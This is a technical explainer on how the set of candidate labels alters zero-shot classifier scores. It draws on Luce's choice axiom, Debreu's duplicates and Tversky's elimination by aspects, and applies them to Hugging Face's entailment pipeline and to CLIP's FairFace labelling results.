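# How the Labels Offered to a Classifier Change Its Scores

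## How a list of candidate labels enters a score

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam. Older classifiers can use only the categories they learned from texts that people had already labelled. A zero-shot classifier lets its user supply the categories as candidate labels, which can be names or short descriptions. It returns a score for each label, usually a probability, even if the label never occurred in its training. An online forum that uses the labels "threat", "insult" and "neutral" can later add "intimidation" without retraining the classifier.

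The score for "threat" may change when the other labels on the list change, even though the message and the label "threat" stay the same. People who use such scores rarely allow for this. They compare a score with a fixed limit, store it, or compare it with a score from another day. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) say in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* that each of these uses assumes an option's probability depends only on the text and that option, not on the other options listed. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the classifier turns a list into numbers.

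### From logits to probabilities

The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a better fit. For example, an invented message might have logits of 2.0 for "threat", 1.0 for "insult" and 0.1 for "neutral".

The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities in two steps. It first raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives the labels positive strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. It then divides each strength by their total, 11.21, so "threat" gets 0.66, "insult" 0.24 and "neutral" 0.10. These normalised scores always add up to one, so any increase in one label's score means an equal decrease across the others.

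The sigmoid function converts each logit *x* separately into 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.52 for the same three labels. These scores add up to 2.14. They don't need to add up to 1 if each label is a separate yes/no question, since a message can be both a threat and an insult.

With only two labels, softmax gives the same result as a sigmoid of the difference between their logits. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves its output unchanged but raises the sigmoid for "threat" from 0.88 to 0.99. A sigmoid therefore requires that a logit of zero mean even odds of yes and no. Training only through softmax does not teach a model to put zero there, so passing its logits through a sigmoid may not produce usable probabilities.

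A threshold is the score above which a system acts. For example, the forum might hide every message that scores more than 0.5 for "threat". Calibration is agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If the classifier is well calibrated, 70% of the messages that score 0.7 for "threat" are threats. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, groups predictions with similar scores into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps.

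### What one more label does

The forum now adds the label "intimidation" to its list, and the logits of the existing labels stay the same. The new label means much the same as "threat" and also has a logit of 2.0.

| Labels offered | threat | insult | neutral | intimidation | threat ÷ neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threat, insult, neutral | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | – | 6.7 |
| threat, neutral | 0.87 | – | 0.13 | – | 6.7 |
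| threat, insult, neutral, intimidation | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 6.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the forum hides the message under the first two lists and publishes it under the last. The choice of list also affects calibration. If 66% of such messages are threats, a score of 0.66 is right on average, and the 0.40 that the same messages get from the longer list is 26 percentage points too low.

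Adding a label shrinks every old score in the same proportion. Let *T* be the total strength of the old labels, and let the new label have strength *wT*. An old label with strength *v* used to score *v*/*T*. It now scores *v*/(*T* + *wT*), which is the old score multiplied by 1/(1 + *w*), a factor that does not depend on *v*. In the table, *w* is 7.39/11.21, or 0.66, so the factor is 0.60 and an old score of 0.66 becomes 0.40.

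The new label scores *w*/(1 + *w*), so the factor equals one minus that score and is easy to apply without knowing any logits. Removing a label means dividing the remaining scores by this factor. "Insult" scored 0.24, so removing it divides the other scores by 0.76 and raises "threat" to 0.87. *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a chapter of the manual for the statistics program Stata, applies the same arithmetic to travel. In its example, someone drives twice as often as they walk. If a new bus takes a quarter of their trips, the model predicts 0.5 for the car and 0.25 for walking, so the ratio is still two to one.

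Many irrelevant labels can together lower a score substantially, even if each scores very little. A hundred irrelevant labels with logits of −2.0 would each score about half a percent, but together they would lower the score for "threat" from 0.66 to 0.30. Adding an exact clone of a label, with the same meaning and the same logit, changes the original label's score from *p* to *p*/(1 + *p*). This can never exceed one half, so a label with an exact clone on the list cannot pass a threshold of 0.5, however clearly the text fits it.

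The ratio of two labels' probabilities is steadier than their individual scores. Researchers usually express it as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio, measured in nats. The log-odds of "threat" against "neutral" are 1.9, the difference between their logits. A shift of 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles or halves the ratio, whatever its starting value.

### Two routes from the list to the score

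In the table, the list of labels affected the scores only through the total that softmax divides by. This is true of any classifier that matches the text against one label at a time, because it computes the logit for "threat" from only the message and the word "threat". Adding or removing a label therefore changes the other labels' scores but not the ratios between them. This makes it possible to work out the scores for a shorter list by hand from those for a longer one, as with the removal of "insult".

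The list can also change the logits themselves if the model takes all the labels as input before it scores any of them, as a language model does when its prompt lists the options. Suppose adding "intimidation" lowers the logit of "threat" from 2.0 to 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. "Threat" now scores 0.29 instead of 0.40, and its ratio to "neutral" falls from 6.7 to 4.1. Of the whole drop from 0.66, the larger total accounts for 26 points and the lower logit for another 11. Finding those 11 points requires running the model on the new list, because they can't be calculated from the old scores.

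Log-odds separate the two effects because they stay at 1.9 when only the total changes but fall to 1.4 when the logit changes. A test of whether the list affects how a model evaluates the text should therefore use the ratio of two labels' scores, since a single label's score mixes both effects. Rajput and colleagues found that adding one option typically caused shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 nats in a model that scores options independently, and 0.70 to 1.10 nats in one whose prompt lists them all.

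### Luce's choice axiom

Psychologists and economists studied this problem in people choosing among goods long before zero-shot classifiers existed. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom. Under this axiom, when a list of options is shortened, the new probability of each remaining option equals its old probability divided by the combined old probability of all the remaining options. The same division raised "threat" from 0.66 to 0.87.

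The axiom has a simple equivalent. As Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, sets out, choices satisfy it exactly when each option *i* has a positive strength *v*(*i*) such that

P(*i* from list *S*) = *v*(*i*) / (sum of *v* over all options in *S*).

The strengths are unique except for a common multiplier. Any option can serve as the reference, and each option's strength is then the ratio of its share to the reference's share. Under the axiom, these ratios are the same on every list, so they determine all the shares. Adding or removing other options therefore does not change P(A)/P(B), a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

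Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that Luce's rule underlies every logistic regression on choice data, and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists use it under the name softmax. Softmax is Luce's rule with *e* to the power of the logit as the strength, so a classifier with fixed logits and a softmax at the end satisfies IIA by construction. A classifier that takes the whole list as input may or may not satisfy IIA.

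An older theory, from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, shows what Luce's rule assumes. In Thurstone's theory, each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and the chooser takes whichever option is highest at that moment. If the noise terms are independent and follow a skewed distribution called the double exponential, the choices obey Luce's rule exactly, a result that Yellott credits to Holman and Marley. Economists call this version the multinomial logit model. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) identifies the independence of the noise as the model's key assumption.

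People's choices do not always follow the rule, and how much they value an option seems to depend partly on the other options offered with it. The rule implies that if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In an experiment with three gambles of equal expected value, which Rieskamp and colleagues review, people chose A over B at a rate of 0.59 and B over C at a rate of 0.72. The rate for A over C should therefore have been at least 0.72, but it was 0.51, probably because B and C had similar chances of winning, 5% and 9%, which made the difference between their prizes stand out. In other studies in the review, the condition failed for 25% of the possible triplets of gambles, and for 46% of triplets when people chose which celebrity to talk to for an hour.

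### Debreu's near-duplicates

The best-known objection to Luce's rule came from the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. His example used two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, but it is usually retold with vehicles. Rodríguez's lecture notes present it as the "red/blue bus" problem. At first, half of all travellers take the train and half take the blue bus. Then a red bus starts running on the same route. Luce's rule keeps the ratio of train to blue bus at one, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a third. The rule therefore predicts that a third of train passengers will switch to a bus, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. The common-sense prediction is that half of travellers will still take the train and a quarter will take each bus.

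McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, uses a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim to explain where Luce's rule goes wrong. The choice between a pony and a bicycle depends largely on a taste for animals or for machines, so a person who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other. The noise in the two bicycles' values is therefore mostly shared. Luce's rule treats it as two separate draws, which gives the bicycles two chances to win when they should have little more than one.

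With words as options, near-duplicates are hard to avoid. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the example of guessing a person's favourite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets one half. If "feline" is added, a Luce-type model lowers "dog" to one third, although people's preferences haven't changed. The paper is about training chatbots on people's choices among candidate answers, which commonly involves fitting a formula of Luce's form to those choices. In that setting, the error can also raise the score of the option without near-duplicates. They trained on sets of four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, and the fitted scores were higher for GPT-3.5 even when a large majority of judges preferred GPT-4's answers. Vote-splitting is enough to produce this. If 70% of judges want a GPT-4 answer and split evenly among three similar ones, each gets about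 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

Duplicates don't distort the totals when every option has the same number of them. Yellott compares a choice among coffee, tea and milk with a choice from a tray that holds *k* identical cups of each. Under Luce's rule, the total probability of choosing coffee is the same in both cases. Similarly, a label list with three synonyms for every category keeps the same category totals if the synonyms have equal logits and someone adds up their scores. Uneven lists can distort the totals, and lists that people write for a purpose tend to be uneven. For example, a safety team may well name six kinds of abuse and one kind of ordinary message.

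### Tversky's elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory of choice in which the similarity between options affects which one is chosen. Each option is a set of aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser ignores aspects that all the remaining options share, because those can't rule any option out. The process repeats until one option is left.

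Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, apply the procedure to Debreu's records. The aspects are "Beethoven", "Debussy" and one small feature peculiar to each Beethoven recording, such as its orchestra. If the first two each have a weight of 1 and the small features 0.01 each, Debussy's chance is 0.498 with one Beethoven record available and 1/2.02, or 0.495, with both. The two Beethoven records split the remainder. As the small weights approach zero, the second recording's share comes entirely from the first.

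We can therefore distinguish the two theories by adding a clone of an existing label. For example, we could add "intimidation", as a perfect synonym of "threat", to the forum's two-label list, where "threat" scores 0.87 and "neutral" scores 0.13.

| | neutral | threat | intimidation | Shift in log-odds, neutral against threat | Shift in log-odds, neutral against both synonyms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
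| Before | 0.13 | 0.87 | – | – | – |
| Luce | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 | +0.69 | 0 |

Under both theories, adding a synonym cuts the score of "threat" roughly in half. Under Luce's rule, "neutral" also loses nearly half its score, and the two hostile labels together score 0.93, up from 0.87 for "threat" alone. Under Tversky's elimination by aspects, their combined score stays at 0.87. Adding up the scores of synonyms therefore recovers the original score exactly if a classifier follows Tversky's theory, but gives an inflated total if it follows Luce's.

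Under Tversky's pattern, adding labels can reverse the order of two labels already on the list, which never happens under Luce's rule. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) describes a related rule in which the chooser first picks an attribute and then an option that has it. If "bus" has a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2, any single bus scores 0.6 against the train's 0.4. With three buses in different colours, each bus scores 0.2 and the train still scores 0.4, the highest of any option. A classifier that worked this way could rate a message as more likely a threat than not and still report "neutral" as its top label if the list held three words for "threat".

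Their definition of a duplicate is also useful for label lists. Two options are duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the probabilities of all remaining options unchanged. Whether two options are duplicates therefore depends on the chooser as well as the options. A dictionary can suggest that "intimidation" is a duplicate of "threat", but testing this requires the classifier's scores.

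### The other IIA

In social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to a different property. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the requirement that the group's choice between A and B may depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. The list of options stays fixed, while voters' rankings of the other options vary.

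Their example of five voters shows the difference. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, gives red 7 points and blue 6. If the first two voters had ranked blue second and green last, blue would have won by 8 to 7, although no voter would have changed their order of red and blue. This violates the voting property, even though no one added or removed an option. Luce's condition covers only such additions and removals, and does not involve voters.

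### Two readings of a label's probability

A change in scores is an error only under some interpretations of the scores. If a company sends each customer message to exactly one of four departments, a score is the probability that a department is the right one, given that the right one is on the list, so it should change when the list does. If the company closes a department and redirects its mail before sorting, each remaining department becomes a more likely destination for the messages that are left. In the forum example, 0.87 is correct if the message is known to be either a threat or neutral, and 0.66 is correct if it could also be an insult.

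A moderator deciding whether to hide a message wants to know how likely it is to be a threat at all, and the answer should not depend on which other labels are offered. If exactly one label on the list is always correct, this probability equals the probability that "threat" is the label picked. The two differ when the list leaves out the right answer or contains several. A clone creates the second problem, because a message can be both a threat and intimidation, so a score of 0.40 for each is at best the probability that that label is picked. Rajput and colleagues recommend reading the probabilities of the commercial model they tested as relative to the option list. A stored score is then hard to interpret unless the list is stored with it.

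If a score is read as a probability conditional on the answer being on the list, shortening the list should rescale the remaining labels' probabilities without changing their ratios. This reading justifies a change in the normalizing total, but it does not generally justify a change in the logits.

Labels whose meaning depends on the list are an exception. Suppose the forum offers only "threat" and "other", scored 0.66 and 0.34, and then adds "insult". Insulting messages no longer belong under "other", so a correct classifier would move 0.24 from "other" to "insult" and leave "threat" at 0.66. The ratio of "threat" to "other" would rise from 1.9 to 6.6, violating IIA. A classifier with fixed logits cannot make this change because its logit for "other" stays the same when "insult" is added. It would keep the ratio at 1.9 and lower "threat" to 0.53.

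## Zero-shot classification by entailment: one model, two ways to score

Many zero-shot text classifiers are models built for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They process each label in a separate run, so a label's logits cannot depend on the other labels in the list. The label's final score can still depend on them, because popular software for running these models offers two formulas for turning logits into scores, and the default formula makes the scores of all the labels sum to one.

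### Labels as hypotheses

Natural language inference is the task of classifying the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis true, contradicts it if it makes the hypothesis false, and is neutral if it does neither. A model for this task computes a logit for each of the three relations and converts these to probabilities with a softmax. In SHAP's tutorial *Multi-Input Text Explanation*, the premise is that a boy is jumping on a skateboard in the middle of a red bridge, and the hypothesis is that he skates down the sidewalk. The model gives contradiction a probability of 99.95%, neutral 0.03% and entailment 0.02%. Developers often train such models on MNLI, a dataset of crowd-sourced sentence pairs. According to Azure AI's documentation page *roberta large mnli*, the premises in MNLI come from ten sources, including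 transcribed speech.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used such models to classify texts. The text served as the premise, and a template turned each label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports" for a topic or "this text expresses anger" for an emotion. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on MNLI and two other inference datasets, after merging neutral and contradiction into one category, "non-entailment". The classifier then classified each label separately as entailed or not. If several labels were entailed in a task that allowed only one, it returned the most probable. If none were entailed, it returned "none".

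Their best system combined three models. Without training on any labelled questions, it chose the right topic from ten options for 45.7% of questions from Yahoo Answers, compared with 10% for always naming the same topic. Its F1 score was 0.25 for classifying emotions and 0.38 for classifying kinds of emergency. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that are returned), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

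### Two formulas in one pipeline

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for running them, packaged this approach as a "zero-shot classification pipeline". MindNLP's *zero_shot_classification*, a version of the pipeline for another software framework, includes the full code. The pipeline takes a text and a list of labels and goes through four steps:

1. It inserts each label into a template. The default template is "This example is {}.", so the label "art" becomes "This example is art."
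2. It pairs the text with each hypothesis and runs the model once per pair. A list of 100 labels takes 100 runs, a cost that some newer encoders avoid by reading all the labels together.
3. It collects the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction from each run.
4. It turns the logits into scores with one of two formulas.

By default, the pipeline applies a softmax across the entailment logits of all the labels, so the scores add up to one. It ignores the neutral and contradiction logits. If the caller sets multi_label to True, the pipeline instead scores each label separately, with a softmax over that label's entailment and contradiction logits, and the scores need not add up to one.

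The default formula has the properties of Luce's rule, with fixed logits and a shared total. In an example from MindNLP's documentation, bart-large-mnli, a Facebook model trained on MNLI, classifies an urgent complaint about a broken iPhone. The scores are 0.504 for "urgent", 0.479 for "phone", 0.013 for "computer", 0.003 for "not urgent" and 0.002 for "tablet". The list combines two questions, how urgent the message is and which device it concerns, and the right answers to both have to share one total. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore reject both "urgent" and "phone". Without "phone" on the list, "urgent" would score 0.504 divided by 0.521, or 0.97.

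Per-label scores don't have this problem, because each depends only on the text, the template and its own label. A caller can therefore submit 100 labels at once or in ten batches of ten and get the same scores. Under the default formula, the scores in each of the ten batches would sum to one separately, so each batch would have its own top label and scores couldn't be compared across batches.

### The cheese example

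In *Different results than Inference API*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, a user complained of absurd results when none of the labels fitted the text. When the only labels were "art" and "war", the sentence "i like eating cheese" scored 0.64 for "art". Someone replied that this was normal and that the user should set multi_label=True.

The user did not post the logits, but the following invented ones reproduce the score.

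| Label | Entailment logit | Contradiction logit | Default score | Per-label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| art | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| war | −1.58 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

For both labels, the contradiction logit is much higher than the entailment logit, so the per-label scores are close to zero. The default formula ignores the contradiction logits and divides a total score of 1 between the two labels, even though neither fits. With two labels, a score of 0.64 shows only that one entailment logit is 0.58 higher than the other, because ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.58. A review of a war painting would also score 0.64 for "art" if its entailment logits were 4.0 for "art" and 3.42 for the other label.

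If the list has only one label, the pipeline uses the per-label formula whatever the setting of multi_label, because a softmax across one label would always return 1. The next table shows the score for "art" as the list grows. The added label "food" has an invented entailment logit of 3.0 and a contradiction logit of −2.0.

| Labels offered | "art", default | "art", multi_label=True |
|---|---|---|
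| art | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| art, war | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| art, war, food | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Under Luce's rule, adding a label can only lower the scores of the others. Here adding "war" raises "art" from 0.05 to 0.64, because the pipeline switches formulas, without issuing a warning, when the list reaches two labels. A developer who sets a threshold by testing "art" alone and then adds a second label is applying that threshold to scores on a different scale.

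Labels that don't fit can score much higher than 0.64. In *Appropriate scores for cut off*, sgjohnson reported that a physics abstract about pairs of photons scored 0.927 for "deep learning", and asked what score would be high enough to trust. The reply attributed the score to the default formula, which must favour one label even if none fits, and again recommended multi_label=True. The user agreed that the formula was the cause. Hugging Face's hosted version had given the same abstract 0.656, and the user had first attributed the difference to a missing template.

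### Logits from separate runs

Another weakness of the default formula is that it compares entailment logits across runs. Training on inference teaches the model to get three probabilities right for one pair of sentences at a time. Those probabilities depend only on the differences among the three logits of that run. Adding 1 to all three logits for "art" would leave the probabilities for "This example is art" unchanged and the per-label score at 0.05, but it would raise the default score from 0.64 to 0.83.

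The two formulas can therefore give different labels the top score. Suppose a message has entailment and contradiction logits of 2.0 and 1.0 for "threat", and of 1.5 and −3.0 for "insult". By default, "threat" scores 0.62 and "insult" 0.38, but with multi_label=True, "threat" scores 0.73 and "insult" 0.99. Such reversals may be uncommon, since picking the label with the highest entailment logit works fairly well on benchmarks, but nothing in the training prevents them.

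### The neutral logit

Per-label scores avoid the comparison across runs, but they leave out the neutral logit. The sample code on Hugging Face's page for bart-large-mnli includes the comment "we throw away 'neutral'" and treats the resulting score as the probability that the label is true. But the score is the probability of entailment, assuming the text either entails or contradicts the hypothesis.

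This matters because a label unrelated to a text is often neutral. Suppose the forum from the earlier examples checks the message "the meeting is on Tuesday" against the label "threat", and the logits are 0.5 for entailment, 0.0 for contradiction and 4.0 for neutral. A softmax over all three gives neutral 0.95, entailment 0.03 and contradiction 0.02. The pipeline drops neutral, applies the softmax to the other two logits and returns 0.62 for entailment, so a forum with a threshold of 0.5 would hide the message. Yin and colleagues' merged category avoids this error because it counts a neutral relation against the label.

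Some inference models have only two outputs, entailment and non-entailment. For these, Informers' *ZeroShotClassificationPipeline*, a Ruby version of the software, uses the non-entailment logit in place of the contradiction logit. The per-label score then does count neutral cases against the label. The same setting can therefore produce two different quantities, depending on which model the user loads.

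In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) trained two versions of each of three large entailment classifiers, one with neutral merged into non-entailment and one with all three relations kept separate. The average F1 of the two versions differed by at most 0.01. However, the benchmark always picks the label with the highest entailment logit, so the result shows that merging makes little difference to the choice of the best label, but not how many unrelated texts would pass a threshold.

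### The wording of the hypothesis

A per-label score depends heavily on the label's wording, though not on the other labels. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user entered a short text about bagels and favourite flavours of cream cheese. With multi_label=True and a compressed version of bart-large-mnli, five spellings of one label scored as follows.

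| Label | Per-label score |
|---|---|
| food & drink | 0.60 |
| food and drink | 0.47 |
| Food & Drink | 0.18 |
| Food and Drink | 0.12 |
| Foods & Drinks | 0.01 |

Only one of the five spellings passed a threshold of 0.5. The odds implied by the highest score were 113 times those implied by the lowest, a gap of 4.7 nats. But all five scored far above "technology", which got 0.0003, so the right topic ranked above the wrong one whichever spelling was used.

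The template also affects the scores. *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) tested four entailment models on abusive speech and found that changing the verb in the template moved the average F1 by about 0.20 in either direction. The four models got their best results with three different templates. Changing the name of the harmless category from "neither", the datasets' label, to "neutral speech" also improved results, because "neither" does not describe the text when used in a hypothesis.

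Replacing a label's name with a longer explanation can lower a classifier's scores. Yin and colleagues compared label names with dictionary definitions, such as "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition" for sports. One of their three models classified topics with 44.9% accuracy using names and 14.5% using definitions. Seven years later, Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026), in *EpiLens*, sorted epidemiology papers with a newer entailment model and found that replacing label names with one-sentence definitions lowered its scores on most tasks.

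*Political DEBATE*, a 2024 paper on classifiers for political texts, addresses the problem in training. "This document is about Trump" and "This text discusses Trump" should lead to the same classification, so the researchers had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each training hypothesis. They removed those that strayed from the original meaning and assigned the versions to documents at random. With some further swaps of common words, this produced 2,834 different hypotheses.

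Users can also try several templates on labelled examples and keep the best. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, did this for bart-large-mnli with multi_label=True, choosing among three templates on 200 examples from each of six datasets. Selecting a template this way improved results on two datasets and worsened them on four. F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on Reuters news articles, but fell from 0.33 to 0.16 on Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". The Jigsaw sample may have been too small. Its comments carry 0.2 labels on average, so 200 of them contain only about 40 labels, spread over six categories.

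### Choosing a cut-off

Setting multi_label=True makes it possible to reject every label, but the user must then choose a score threshold. In the forum thread, a user with about 100 labels reported many per-label scores above 0.9. The pipeline's author replied that this "will just happen sometimes" and recommended the default formula where possible, explaining that picking the right label out of several is much easier than judging from a label's name alone whether it applies. To choose a threshold, the author suggested trying many examples and seeing which value works best.

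This advice conflicts with the replies about cheese and photons because they concern different tasks. The default formula suits a list with exactly one correct label, and the author's argument holds there. If the list may contain no correct label, the default score cannot show whether it does, so a per-label score is more informative, even if it is unreliable.

Devine, Koh and Blincoe (2021), in *Evaluating Software User Feedback Classifiers on Unseen Apps, Datasets, and Metadata*, applied a cut-off of 0.5 to scores from bart-large-mnli to find bug reports and feature requests in app reviews, forum posts and tweets. They do not name the scoring mode, but they ran each task as a yes/no decision with a single label, "bug report" or "feature request", and the standard pipeline always scores a single label with the per-label formula. If they had offered both labels together in the default mode,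 the two scores would have added up to one, and practically every message would have counted as either a bug report or a feature request.

The zero-shot model's F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.74 for bug reports across seven datasets, and from 0.15 to 0.52 for feature requests across six. On five of the seven bug datasets and four of the six feature datasets, it beat every classifier trained on a different dataset.

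The highest of these results, an F1 of 0.74, came from a dataset in which 69% of the messages were bug reports. A program that called every message a bug report would have done better, with an F1 of about 0.82. In the dataset with the lowest F1 for bug reports, they made up 9.5% of messages. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 ignores these differences. The score comes from a model trained on MNLI, in which roughly a third of the pairs are entailments, and it does not reflect how common bug reports are in a particular forum. Developers who want calibrated scores therefore usually have to adjust them on labelled examples from the task.

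One adjusted threshold may not work for a whole list of labels. Kumar also tried a separate threshold for each label, and used whichever approach gave the best F1 on the 200 labelled examples.

Perri and colleagues found that the same method worked much better for some labels than for others. They gave their model the titles and abstracts of 214 papers and kept every label whose entailment score cleared a threshold. They then compared these labels with ones assigned by hand, measuring agreement as the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. Agreement was 0.709 for the part of the world a paper covered and 0.018 for the type of data it used. The model almost never returned "Traditional", the most common data type, which includes case counts and hospital admissions. Papers that use such data rarely call it traditional, whereas those that use mobility or economic data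 usually say so. A simple classifier trained on the hand-assigned labels scored 0.854 on the same task.

When a model is trained on examples of only some labels, those labels tend to get higher scores than new ones, which makes scores harder to compare on a list that contains both. Yin and colleagues corrected for this by choosing a trained label over a new one only if its probability was more than 0.05 higher.

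### How good the classifiers are

Early tests cast doubt on whether training on inference helped with classification at all. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on MNLI five times with different settings and random starting points. The five models were almost equally good at inference, with accuracies between 90.0% and 90.8%, but their classification accuracy varied widely. It ranged from 50.0% to 77.7% on a set of news articles with four topics, and from 26.9% to 50.2% on the Yahoo questions. Selecting models by their performance on labelled classification examples narrowed these ranges, but zero-shot classification is supposed to make such examples unnecessary.

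They also tested BERT without training it on inference. BERT's original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another in a document, and they used this prediction to match texts with hypotheses. When the hypothesis came before the text, untuned BERT reached 53.1% on the Yahoo questions, compared with 49.1% for the best model trained on MNLI. On film reviews it reached 79.7%, compared with 67.5%. It did worse than the best inference models on emotions and emergencies, where all the systems were weak.

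Another of their tests suggests why a label's wording matters so much. When they randomly shuffled the words of each input, no model's accuracy fell on the news articles, and accuracy on the other datasets fell by less than 14 percentage points. The models seemed to rely largely on individual words, so a label that shares vocabulary with the text has an advantage over an equally accurate one that doesn't.

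Newer entailment classifiers are better, but other kinds of model have overtaken them. Aarab compared 38 models on 22 English datasets. The best entailment classifier had an average F1 of 0.60, and bart-large-mnli, still a common choice, had 0.51. The best entailment classifier's scores still varied widely by task, averaging 0.90 on sentiment, 0.50 on topics and 0.42 on emotions. Three untuned encoders averaged only 0.27 to 0.30. This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, because Aarab scored these encoders by the similarity between their representations of the text and the label, not by next-sentence prediction.

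Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a much larger model built to judge how relevant a document is to a search query, had the highest average, 0.72. Aarab used the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. Like an entailment model, the reranker can score one label at a time, so its logits for a label need not depend on the other labels on the list. The benchmark measures only whether the top label is correct, so a model that does well on it may still give scores unsuitable for a threshold.

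## Image classification: what changed when CLIP was offered the label "child"

Image classifiers can also take their labels from the user. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, scores a picture against each label separately, much as an entailment classifier does with a text, and then usually scales the scores to add up to one. OpenAI's researchers found that adding the label "child" to one list of labels moved nearly a quarter of the portraits of people under 20 out of categories such as "criminal" and "animal".

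### How CLIP scores a label

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as working out which of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text belonged to a given image. Training on this task brings the vectors of images and their captions closer together.

To classify a picture, the user writes each label as a short caption, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1, between the picture's vector and each caption's vector, then multiplies it by a constant learned in training. The results are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. If the constant is 100, similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" become logits of 27 and 25, and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The sample code in OpenAI's *Model Card* applies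 the softmax to whatever texts the user supplies. Users downloaded that version of CLIP 23.7 million times in one month of 2026.

Because CLIP processes each caption without the others, a label's logit does not depend on the list, and the probabilities follow Luce's rule.

### Portraits with and without "child"

The researchers had CLIP choose among 21 labels for each of 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a set of face photos balanced by age, gender and race. Fourteen labels combined one of FairFace's seven race categories with a gender, three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The researchers wanted to see whether CLIP gave the seven degrading labels to some groups more often than to others.

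CLIP put 4.9% of all portraits in a non-human category. The rate was about 14% for portraits of Black people and less than 8% for every other group. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. It made both kinds of error most often with people under 20, giving about 18% of them crime-related labels and 14% non-human labels. The researchers therefore added "child" to the list of labels and classified the images again.

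| Age | Degrading label, original list | Degrading label, with "child" added | Share of these errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% | 92% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% | 88% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% | 50% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% | 8% |

In the older age groups, the rate fell by one percentage point or less. For everyone under 20 together, OpenAI reports that it fell from about 32.3% to about 8.7%.

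Adding "child" left the logits of the 21 old labels unchanged, so a portrait could change category only by moving to "child". The fall from 35.0% to 4.3% therefore means that in 30.7% of the portraits of children aged 3 to 9, "child" outscored a degrading label that had previously scored highest.

The size of the effect depends on counting only the top label. As explained earlier, a new label with *w* times the combined strength of the old ones multiplies every old score by 1/(1 + *w*). The new label comes top if *w* is larger than the old top score, which can be low with 21 labels. Suppose "thief" has the top score for a portrait, 0.25, and "child" is added with a *w* of 0.30. "Child" then comes top with 0.23, although the score for "thief" has fallen by only six percentage points, to 0.19. A shop that raised an alarm whenever "thief" scored above 0.15 would still raise it.

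Adding "child" therefore changed CLIP's answers without changing its associations. For each portrait, the gap between the scores for "thief" and the race-and-gender labels stayed exactly the same. The original list was partly at fault because it had no label specific to small children. But every portrait had a label that gave the person's race and gender at least roughly, and a sound classifier would have scored that label above "thief" or "animal". The longer list hardly changed the rates for adults, so most of the errors remained.

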